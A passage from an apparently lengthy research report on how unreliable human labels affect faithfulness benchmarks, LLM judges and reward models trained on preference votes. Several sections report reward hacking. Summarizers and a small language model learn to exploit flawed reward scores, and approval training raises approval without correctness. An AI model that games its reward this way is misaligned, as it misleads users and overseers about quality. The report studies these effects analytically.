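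The experts' and crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation. In one summary, a palace guard slipped in an incident "caught on camera camera camera". The experts found it factually correct but badly written, and gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently because they counted the repetition as a factual problem. Extra votes from workers who misunderstood the question in this way would not have helped.

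In a second round, the experts reconsidered scores that were more than two points away from a colleague's, with their colleagues' scores visible. Alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this second round could pull scores towards the average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical.

### Two rules, two sets of labels

A 1-to-5 score still has to be converted into a yes-or-no label. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) converted 11 datasets this way so that researchers could test automatic judges on all of them. They count a SummEval summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. For QAGS, the dataset that Wang and colleagues collected, they take the majority vote on each sentence and require every sentence to pass.

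Requiring unanimity rather than a majority makes a large difference even with good raters. The table shows a hypothetical case in which each expert independently accepts 90% of faithful summaries and 30% of unfaithful ones.

| Rule | Faithful summaries that pass | Unfaithful summaries that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All three experts must accept | 73% | 3% |
| Two of three must accept | 97% | 22% |

The strict rule would suit someone who wants summaries that are almost certainly free of errors. In a test set for judges, it would mark more than a quarter of the faithful summaries as errors, and a judge that correctly accepted them would lose points.

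SummEval's experts must have been more generous than this, or less independent, because 81.6% of its summaries passed. But the second round did little to change the scores that matter most under this rule. One 4 alongside two 5s was too small a difference to trigger a review, but it makes the summary "inconsistent", just as three 1s would.

The share of outputs judged consistent also depends on whether the unit is a sentence or a whole summary. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by majority vote, 74% of the CNN/DailyMail sentences in QAGS are consistent. Only 48% of the summaries are consistent, because one inconsistent sentence is enough to fail a summary.

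Even a published rule doesn't guarantee the same labels. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) state the same all-fives rule for SummEval as *TRUE* but report that 90.6% of summaries are consistent, compared with 81.6% in *TRUE*. Their version has 1,700 summaries instead of 1,600, but even if all 100 extra summaries were consistent, they would raise the *TRUE* figure only to 83%. The two teams must have processed the scores differently. If both benchmarks include the same 1,600 summaries, at least 130 of these have opposite labels.

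### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Wrong labels limit how well a good judge can score. Suppose a judge is right with probability $j$ and the labels are right with probability $r$. With two possible labels and independent errors, the judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$jr+(1-j)(1-r)$$

If the labels are 85% right, a judge that is 95% right scores 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5% against them, and a perfect judge scores 85%. A judge that copies all the raters' mistakes scores 100%, although it is right only 85% of the time.

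Bad labels also shrink the measured differences between judges. Judges that are 95% and 90% right would score 81.5% and 78%, so the 5-point gap between them becomes 3.5 points and takes more test items to detect.

Anyone who knows $r$ can rearrange the formula to estimate $j$, but only if the errors are independent. Without that assumption, a judge that scores 85% against labels that are 85% right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 100%. It is 100% accurate if it disagrees with the labels only where they are wrong. If it disagrees only where they are right, it is wrong about those 15% of items and about another 15% where it matches a wrong label, which leaves it 70% accurate.

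The small model MiniCheck dropped in rank when Seo and colleagues cleaned up items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, possibly because its mistakes matched those in the original labels. MiniCheck scored 73.4 to 72.7 for OpenAI's o1 on the original labels, but 81.2 to o1's 85.4 after the cleanup. On the ambiguous items, scored against their original labels, MiniCheck got 30.9, more than three times o1's score, so its errors may resemble the original raters' more than o1's do. Other large language models chose which items to recheck, which probably also helped o1.

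Many tests of judges don't resolve the problem. *Verify with Caution* (2025) uses LLM-AggreFact, the source of 11 of those 14 datasets, and assumes that its human labels are highly accurate. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation and suggests using a strong judge to find items whose labels need rechecking.

A judge can also lose points because its instructions differ from the raters'. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. If the reference is "George Eliot" and the model adds that her real name was Mary Ann Evans, the answer is factual but not faithful to the reference, so the verdict depends on whether the judge checks factuality or faithfulness.

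Valjakka and colleagues labelled 900 answers for factual correctness and tried seven language models as judges. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct rather than whether the reference supported it. False alarms also made up a smaller share of the errors. The researchers treated one person's labels as correct for all 900 answers. A second person labelled 300 of these, with a kappa of 0.81, which means the two people disagreed on roughly one answer in ten, so even an excellent judge would score below 100%.

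### Rechecking labels with the models' help

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) studied how often the human label is wrong when a judge disagrees with it. They used the *TRUE* labels for SummEval and the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every summary, gave a reason for each verdict, and quoted the first unsupported words they found.

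The human label and both models agreed on about 85% of the SummEval summaries and 83% of those in QAGS. That left 242 conflicts in SummEval and 41 in QAGS. Two of the researchers separately reviewed the first 100 conflicts from SummEval and all 41 from QAGS, then discussed the cases where they disagreed.

When the two models agreed with each other and contradicted the human label, the reviewers usually sided with the models. These counts follow from the published percentages:

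| Verdict of both models | Reviewers agreed, SummEval | Reviewers agreed, QAGS |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 34 of 34 | 9 of 10 |
| Faithful | 21 of 29 | 6 of 11 |
| Both verdicts together | 55 of 63 (87%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |

The study's weakness is that the reviewers saw the models' reasons before making up their own minds. In SummEval, they called the summary unfaithful in 65 of the 71 conflicts where at least one model had marked some words as unsupported, and in 8 of the 29 where neither had. In QAGS, the figures were 29 of 30 and 5 of 11.

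The models may well have found real errors that the original raters missed, because checking one marked phrase is much easier than searching a whole summary. But marking a specific phrase as an error can also persuade reviewers that it is one. The reviewers used their own definitions of hallucination, so they had no written rule for overruling a model that was too strict.

The procedure for settling disagreements also favoured the models. If the reviewers still differed after discussion, the final label was decided by majority vote among the original label, the two models' verdicts and the two reviewers' verdicts. When the models agreed with each other, one reviewer's agreement was enough to give their verdict a majority. The vote can't have decided many cases, because the reviewers initially disagreed on only 17 of the 100 SummEval conflicts and 5 of the 41 in QAGS.

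With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS rose from 88% to 96% and GPT-5 mini's from 86% to 90%. Atasoy and colleagues report about 91% for both models on SummEval, after assuming that the 142 unreviewed conflicts would turn out like the 100 they reviewed. But applying that assumption to their breakdown of the cases gives about 95% for GPT-5 mini and 97% for Gemini.

All of these accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers didn't recheck any summary on which the human label and both models agreed. If all three missed the same error, the wrong label stayed and both models were scored as correct.

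The corrections shifted labels in opposite directions in the two studies, so they don't show that human labels generally err one way. Atasoy and colleagues' review increased the share of summaries labeled unfaithful, from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS. Seo and colleagues' reviewers also saw models' reasoning, but more than half of their corrections changed "not supported" to "supported".

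A team repeating the exercise could have reviewers record one verdict before seeing any reasons and another afterwards. It could also ask a model to argue for the wrong verdict on some sentences with known answers. If reviewers often give in to those arguments, their agreement with the models on the real cases is weaker evidence that the models are right. Checking a random sample of the summaries on which everyone agreed would reveal some of the mistakes that people and models share.

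### Where models and people disagree together

The ceiling formula assumes that a judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found that models and people tend to have trouble with the same texts. They drew 100 texts for each of 14 yes-or-no classification tasks from political science, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers and 13 language models each labelled every text, using the same instructions.

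Disagreement among the models was measured as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. If two of the 13 dissent, it is 0.26.

| Tasks | All three people agreed | People split |
|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models also matched people less often on contested texts. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched a given person on 89% of texts when the other two people agreed with each other, and on 66% when they didn't.

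Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. That is a sensible default for contested texts, but their results don't show that these texts are ambiguous. A text can be hard without having two defensible readings, and models that have learned from human writing may make the same mistakes as people. The tasks also didn't involve checking a text against a source, where much of the difficulty is finding the evidence.

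The best evidence that unclear rules caused some of the disagreement comes from a task whose instructions the researchers rewrote. Alpha among the three annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The annotators had written the new instructions themselves and were labelling the same texts again, so some of that increase may come from shared understanding or memory. The models had neither advantage, and most of the recent ones also moved closer to the human labels. Two small, older models did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

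A team with a limited budget can cheaply find sentences that need more raters or a clearer rule by looking for disagreement between models. It should still send raters a random sample of the sentences on which the models agree.

Some sentences will remain unclear after all this. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range that covers every way of labelling them. If $E$ of $N$ sentences are clearly unfaithful and $U$ are unclear, the error rate lies between

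$$\frac{E}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{E+U}{N}$$

The 6% to 22% range for GPT-5's sentences in VeriGray is an example. The same method can score a judge. If 90 of 1,000 test sentences are unclear and the judge is right about 860 of the other 910, its accuracy is between 86% and 95%. The range is valid only if the team has found all the unclear sentences, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend counting doubtful cases as unclear.

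### Scoring the agreed and contested parts separately

Another option is to score models differently on items where raters agree and items where they don't. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tried this with five yes-or-no questions about 300 TikTok posts. Raters agreed well on whether a post was political and whether it concerned the state of Saxony, so the researchers scored models against the majority label. Raters agreed less on whether a post was intolerant, entertaining or thought-provoking, so for those questions the researchers ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the raters' share.

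They measured the difference with the Brier score and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the two shares, so lower is better. The largest models were best or close to it on the agreed questions, but not always on the contested ones. On intolerance, for example, Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.17 with 12 billion parameters and 0.31 with 27 billion.

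The scores are less informative about the models' judgement than they seem. A program that answered "50%" for every post would never be off by more than 0.5, so its Brier score could not exceed 0.25. All six models did worse, scoring between 0.26 and 0.38 on whether a post was entertaining. All six had been trained to follow instructions, and Ruiz and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the results, because such training tends to make a model more confident. A model that gives the same answer all five times has a share of 0% or 100%, so it is penalised whenever the raters are split.

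That penalty may be fair when raters are judging whether a video is entertaining, but it is often unfair when they are checking faithfulness. If 40% of raters overlook a false claim, the soft label is "40% faithful". A judge that correctly rejects the claim every time gets a Brier score of 0.16 on it, while a judge that accepts it in two of five runs gets a perfect 0. For faithfulness, soft labels make more sense if they are used only for sentences that raters still dispute after seeing each other's reasons.

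### Rankings that survive a change of raters

Developers often want to know only which of several systems is best. Bonagiri and colleagues designed STABLEVAL to produce rankings that don't depend much on who did the rating. It follows the Dawid–Skene steps but doesn't round the resulting probabilities to a single label. A system gets 0.89 points instead of 1 for a summary with an 89% chance of being faithful, and its score is the average over all its summaries.

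To measure stability, Bonagiri and colleagues rank the systems with the full set of raters $R$, rank them again with a random subset $R'$, and compare the two orders:

$$\text{Stability}=\mathbb{E}_{R'}\big[\tau_b(\text{rank}(S_R),\,\text{rank}(S_{R'}))\big]$$

Here $S_R$ stands for the systems' scores from raters $R$, and $\tau_b$ is a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are the same. The researchers tested the method on four real datasets. The last three columns give the average standard deviation of a system's rank across subsets of raters, so lower values mean more stable rankings.

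| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (news summaries) | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was the most stable method on MT-Bench, where raters disagreed a lot, although it ranked the six systems in the same final order as majority voting. It was slightly less stable than the other methods on the medical summaries, but with only two raters and 39 summaries, there was little data for estimating each rater's reliability.

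Bonagiri and colleagues argue that majority voting is unstable whenever one vote decides the label of at least one item. In QAGS, the dataset closest to this report's subject, about a third of the sentences had 2–1 votes. Yet the ranking of the two systems never changed, because 74% of one system's sentences were consistent and only 49% of the other's. A few changed labels can reverse a ranking only when the systems have similar scores.

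QAGS also has too few votes per person for a model of rater reliability. Its 169 raters cast an average of 17 votes each, which can't support STABLEVAL's estimate that the best of them is right 99.9% of the time.

In simulations where the true labels were known, the ordinary Dawid–Skene model gave the most accurate system scores in every setting. With three raters per item, a common number in faithfulness datasets, STABLEVAL's scores were less accurate than those from majority voting. A team that wants to know how often a system makes errors, not just which system makes fewer, would do better with Dawid–Skene.

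Stability also isn't evidence that a ranking is correct, since a method that ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable. STABLEVAL assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If most of them overlook the kind of error that one system makes most often, almost any subset of raters will overlook it too, and the system will consistently rank too high.

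## What reward models learn from contested labels

When most raters overlook a kind of error and developers train on their votes, the next model can learn to make that error more often.

Raters who supply training data usually compare two outputs and choose the better one, instead of judging each as faithful or unfaithful. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving every output a score. Most developers link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

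$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, which for a single comparison is

$$L=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})$$

Suppose three of five raters prefer A. A developer can keep the vote as a soft label, $q=0.6$, or harden it into a win for A, $q=1$. Writing $d$ for the gap $r_A-r_B$, the loss and its slope are

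$$L(d)=-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log(1-\sigma(d))\qquad\qquad L'(d)=\sigma(d)-q$$

With the soft label, the slope is zero when $\sigma(d)=0.6$, so the best gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. For a 4–1 vote, the best gap would be $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. With the hardened label, the slope is $\sigma(d)-1$, which is negative however large $d$ gets. A wider gap therefore always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best gap, and a 3–2 vote has the same effect as a 5–0 vote. Training on all five votes as separate examples gives the same best gap as the soft label.

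In real training, reward gaps stay finite because training stops after a limited number of steps and the same reward model has to fit many other comparisons. Suppose a developer collects five votes on each of many similar pairs, and 60% of people prefer A's style in each. The majority will choose A's style on 68% of the pairs. A reward model trained on the majority votes that treats the pairs as alike will then learn a gap of about 0.77, nearly twice the gap that matches the 60% preference.

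The scores then train another model, and at this step a soft label can lose much of its effect. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a summarizer to maximise

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the summarizer would have written output $y$ before this training, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability afterwards. The second term penalises outputs that have become much more likely. A summarizer that fully maximised this quantity would multiply its original odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a reward gap of $\ln 1.5$ would multiply the odds by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. A summarizer that started out equally likely to write A and B would end up writing A almost every time, even though 40% of raters preferred B. Actual training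 stops short of this maximum but pushes in the same direction.

Soft labels still help when outputs differ in more than one quality. Suppose raters split 3–2 in favour of a smoother style and 4–1 against an invented detail. If the two effects add in log-odds, a smooth summary with the invented detail scores 0.41 − 1.39, or about −1, compared with a plain and faithful one. Hardened labels would discard the difference in size between the two majorities.

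### Random mistakes in the 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but enough went to several for the researchers to measure agreement. The researchers left out comparisons where any rater was indifferent, so choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

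| Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two hired raters | 72% |
| Two researchers, hardest comparisons | 65% |
| Two researchers, easiest comparisons | 80% |
| Two researchers, after discussion | 95% |
| One hired rater and a researcher | 72% |
| Majority of three hired raters and a researcher | 77% |

These figures fit a simple model of random error quite well. If everyone independently chose the better summary 83% of the time, two people would agree on 72% of comparisons, and a majority of three would match a fourth person on 78%, compared with the observed 77%. The 95% agreement after discussion also suggests that the researchers could resolve most of their differences, though some may have just given way.

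Attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but removing them still reduced accuracy. Leaving out labels from raters who agreed less often with the researchers didn't help either.

A reward model can learn which output most people prefer from contested labels if the mistakes are mostly random. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, but one vote in five is reversed by accident. A then gets 74% of the votes, and the gap in reward scores that best fits the votes shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. With enough similar comparisons, the model can still learn to score A higher. Discarding the noisiest votes also discards information about the harder comparisons.

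However, agreement between raters and researchers doesn't show that either group was right. The raters chose the better summary overall, so their votes combine accuracy with coverage, style and length. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, raters preferred summaries that copied from the source, and the summarizer learned to copy heavily. Stiennon and colleagues write that the raters thought that project's summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. More votes from the same raters would have reinforced the preference for copying.

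### When most raters miss the same claim

A reward model can learn to penalise errors that raters notice. Stiennon and colleagues altered human-written summaries by swapping the roles of the people in them, and their larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

Suppose raters choose between two answers about the flooded library. The first stays close to the passage and says the flooded basement held about 4,000 books. The second is reworded, reads better, and says the flood ruined them. Raters who miss this unsupported claim prefer the second answer 80% of the time, and raters who notice it always choose the first. If half the raters miss the claim, the second answer gets 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the votes. If 70% miss it, the second answer gets 56%.

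| Raters who miss the claim | Votes for the reworded answer | Best gap in its favour | Wrong majority, 1 rater | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 70% | 56% | +0.24 | 56% | 61% | 73% | 89% |

Adding raters makes the wrong label less likely in the top row and more likely in the bottom row. The effect reverses when 62.5% of raters miss the claim, because the reworded answer then gets exactly half the votes.

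A soft label doesn't solve this problem. It accurately records that 56% of raters chose the reworded answer, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher even though its claim is unsupported. The gap is small enough that a reward for some other quality could outweigh it.

Training on both kinds of claim at once could make errors harder to find. If half of raters miss one kind of error and 70% miss another, the reward model learns to penalise the more noticeable kind and reward the less noticeable one. Research from 2024 found that training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness.

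Better raters aren't enough if the reward model can't recognise false claims. Suppose one reworded answer in ten contains a false claim, and raters always catch it and reject the answer. If the other reworded answers win 80% of their comparisons, reworded answers still win 72% overall (0.9 × 0.8). A reward model that can't tell which ones contain a false claim will score them all higher, including the false ones. Checking a claim against a long source is difficult for a reward model too, so this could matter more for summaries of long documents than for short ones.

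Mistakes in the scores also matter more as training continues. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against an early reward model with varying intensity. People preferred the lightly trained ones to the original, but with heavier training the summaries got worse while their predicted quality rose, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

### Why people choose different answers

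*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines individual raters' votes in two datasets of paired answers to chatbot users. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The researchers counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

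The researchers then examined samples of the contested pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The table leaves out some smaller categories and the reasons for refusals.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Headings, lists and other formatting | 20% | 32% |
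| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are matters of taste or of how to interpret the request. For example, someone who asked whether to give a gold or silver necklace got one answer of 356 words and another of 53, and neither length is wrong. Only the last row is mainly about correctness.

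Still, the table probably understates how often errors matter. It records the causes the researchers could see in each pair, but a rater may have chosen a longer answer because they missed a false statement in it, and the pair would then look like a disagreement about length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can find errors hard to detect. The researchers' agreement with each other on the causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

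Standard reward models handled contested pairs poorly, whether they were trained on majority labels or on all the individual votes. They scored the two answers in a contested pair about as far apart as the two answers in a pair on which raters agreed. The automatic judge tested on MultiPref had a similar problem. It picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs with a clear favourite.

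Training on every vote didn't help, even though a 3–2 split should lead to a score gap of only 0.41. That calculation applies to pairs whose votes the reward model has learned from. On a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree. It also gives each answer only one score, so it can represent a split only by scoring both answers similarly, as it would for two answers that everyone considers equally good.

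Reward model benchmarks can hide this weakness. For example, *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) discarded 15% of its benchmark examples because raters had conflicting preferences. That makes the remaining labels more reliable, but accuracy on them doesn't measure how a reward model handles disputed pairs.

### Scores with a spread

One response is to predict a range of scores for each answer. In a variance-aware reward model, the score that a rater would give answer A follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$. If the scores for A and B are independent, the probability that a rater prefers A is

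$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model of this kind can distinguish two similar answers from two answers that divide people, because the second pair has larger standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version that allows for correlated scores, as well as a model that predicts the share of raters who would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. The "detection" columns show how often a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one; guessing would score 0.50.

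| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Shares of the five ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The new models predicted raters' choices about as well as the old ones and were better at detecting contested pairs. A detection score of 0.65 could help a team decide which pairs to send to more raters, but it is too low to justify discarding pairs automatically.

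*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that votes on pairs don't determine these spreads uniquely. A 60–40 vote fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number doesn't change the predicted votes.

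Their solution is to collect two more judgements about each answer: whether it is above a low standard of quality, $\tau_1$, and whether it is above a high one, $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of raters who say yes. Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}\qquad\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the standards are at −1 and 1. If 84% of raters say an answer passes the lower standard and 16% say it passes the higher one, then $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is −1, which gives the answer a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, so the answer is more divisive.

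In the experiments, though, these extra labels came from another reward model or from automatic judges, not from groups of raters. Reward models trained with them were more accurate on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. For those trained on MultiPref, accuracy rose from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the labels also contained information from other models about which answers are good, which could raise accuracy even if the predicted spreads were useless. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give an ordinary Bradley-Terry model the same extra information.

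Fang and colleagues' comparison of soft and hardened labels is more useful here because both versions use the same Bradley-Terry model and the same votes. A lower Brier score is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hardened | Brier, soft | Brier, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
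| MultiPref | Human preferences | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | Human preferences | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four rows and hardened labels did better in the first, so keeping the split between annotators doesn't always help. On real human preferences, the reward models trained on hardened labels and the soft-label model trained on HelpSteer3 were so overconfident that predicting 50% every time would have produced a better Brier score.

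Fang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small language model. When the reward model had been trained on hardened labels, the quality of the language model's answers soon fell during training as it learned to exploit flaws in the scores. But another reward model measured the quality, so the result doesn't show whether people would have found the answers worse or whether the answers contained more false claims.

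*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes predicting a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. If $p_A(k)$ is the probability that answer A gets rating $k$, then

$$P(A \succ B)=\sum_{k}p_A(k)\sum_{j<k}p_B(j)$$

A distribution of this kind can have two peaks, one for raters who like an answer and one for those who don't. The paper presents this as a way to capture disagreement. But if developers train on a hardened label, the best solution gives the winner the top rating with certainty and the loser the bottom one, which leaves no disagreement in the prediction. The reported gains of 2.9 to 7.4% are in accuracy at choosing the preferred answer, which doesn't test whether the distribution captures disagreement.

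Predicted ratings could help with the library example. Suppose the 70% of raters who miss the false claim give the reworded answer a 4, those who notice it give it a 1, and everyone gives the plain answer a 3. The reworded answer has the higher average, 3.1 to 3.0. A cautious developer could instead compare the ratings from the least satisfied tenth of raters, where the plain answer scores higher, 3 to 1. Fang and colleagues found that choosing answers by a low point on the predicted curve gave better results than choosing by the middle, again as judged by another reward model.

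However, an answer that 70% of raters like and 30% find too long would have the same distribution. A minority may give an answer a low score because they caught an error or because they dislike bullet points. A developer can use the spread to decide which answers to check, but somebody still has to find out why raters disagree.

### Checking the labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on improving the labels. They collected 40 million preference pairs, used human checks and language models to select 26 million, and trained reward models on that selection. The main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size.

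In one experiment, the researchers tested how much the resources available to human raters matter. The same people checked three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set.

| What the raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new human checks | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
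| Also search engines, language models and a full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The gain of 0.4 may be chance, since the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the checks. The much larger gain of 3.2 came when raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. This is some of the best evidence that raters miss errors when they only read the answers, and that reward models learn from those mistakes. It isn't proof, because the protocol also gave raters clearer rules, the language models may have influenced their opinions, and the benchmarks test taste as well as correctness.

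Liu and colleagues then took pairs they had discarded because the checks contradicted the original label, reversed those labels, and added the pairs to the training data. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels would have taught the reward model nothing, so the original labels must have been wrong more often than right, at least by the standards of the benchmarks. The result is evidence of systematic error in preference data, but it doesn't show how often people make such errors, because most of the labels hadn't come from human raters.

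These findings seem to conflict with Stiennon and colleagues' advice to keep doubtful labels. In an earlier version of the Skywork experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model. The kind of error may explain the difference. Stiennon and colleagues' raters had training and regular feedback, so many of their remaining mistakes could have been random. The Skywork pairs came from more than 40 sources, and language models, which can share the same biases, labeled many of them. A team can find out which kind of error it has by rechecking a few hundred labels with better tools. If the corrections mostly go in one direction, such as against longer answers, more labels of the same kind won't help.

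Liu and colleagues also compared reward models based on Google's Gemma 2 and found that the versions with modified losses scored lower on average than the original. They caution that this may not apply to other models. For correctness, though, there is a stronger case for better checking than for a more elaborate loss, because no loss can recover an error that the raters didn't notice.

### Choices between two acceptable answers

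A rater who has to choose between two answers may consider both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers to 107 questions about local life, religion, language and politics. Each question had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to most of the people who judged them. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards answers that are valid from another point of view.

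The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had more than one majority-approved answer. The figure therefore doesn't show that participants agreed about which answers to accept.

The paper also reports that answers in position A won on 57 questions and answers in position B won on 36, although B got more approvals in total. But 41% of the questions had a tie for first place. If ties went to the alphabetically first position, that could explain much of A's lead.

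Chua and colleagues rightly point out that a rater can accept two answers and still prefer one, while the Bradley-Terry model records only the preference. Like a best-worst choice, a comparison can't show whether either output is faithful. Developers who care about faithfulness therefore need each output judged separately, as in Chua and colleagues' study, but checked against a source.

### Votes that change when people vote again

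Some votes may not reflect any lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that researchers should establish whether raters have stable opinions before deciding how to combine those opinions. In one dataset, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, a rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

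Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater had given identical text very different scores, and attributed 57% of them to the rater having no real opinion. They looked only at inconsistent votes, so this figure doesn't estimate the share among all votes, and they inferred the cause from the content. They also found that removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters gave higher harm scores on average, so filtering may favour a stricter standard as well as removing noise. Some of these raters may have looked consistent only because they scored nearly everything close to the maximum. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether such filtering produces better reward models.

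*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test. Participants compared answers to their own past questions, and one answer in each comparison drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
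| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people agreed with their own earlier choices slightly less often than Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other. The tasks were very different, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement about preferences could come from people who would change their answers if asked again.

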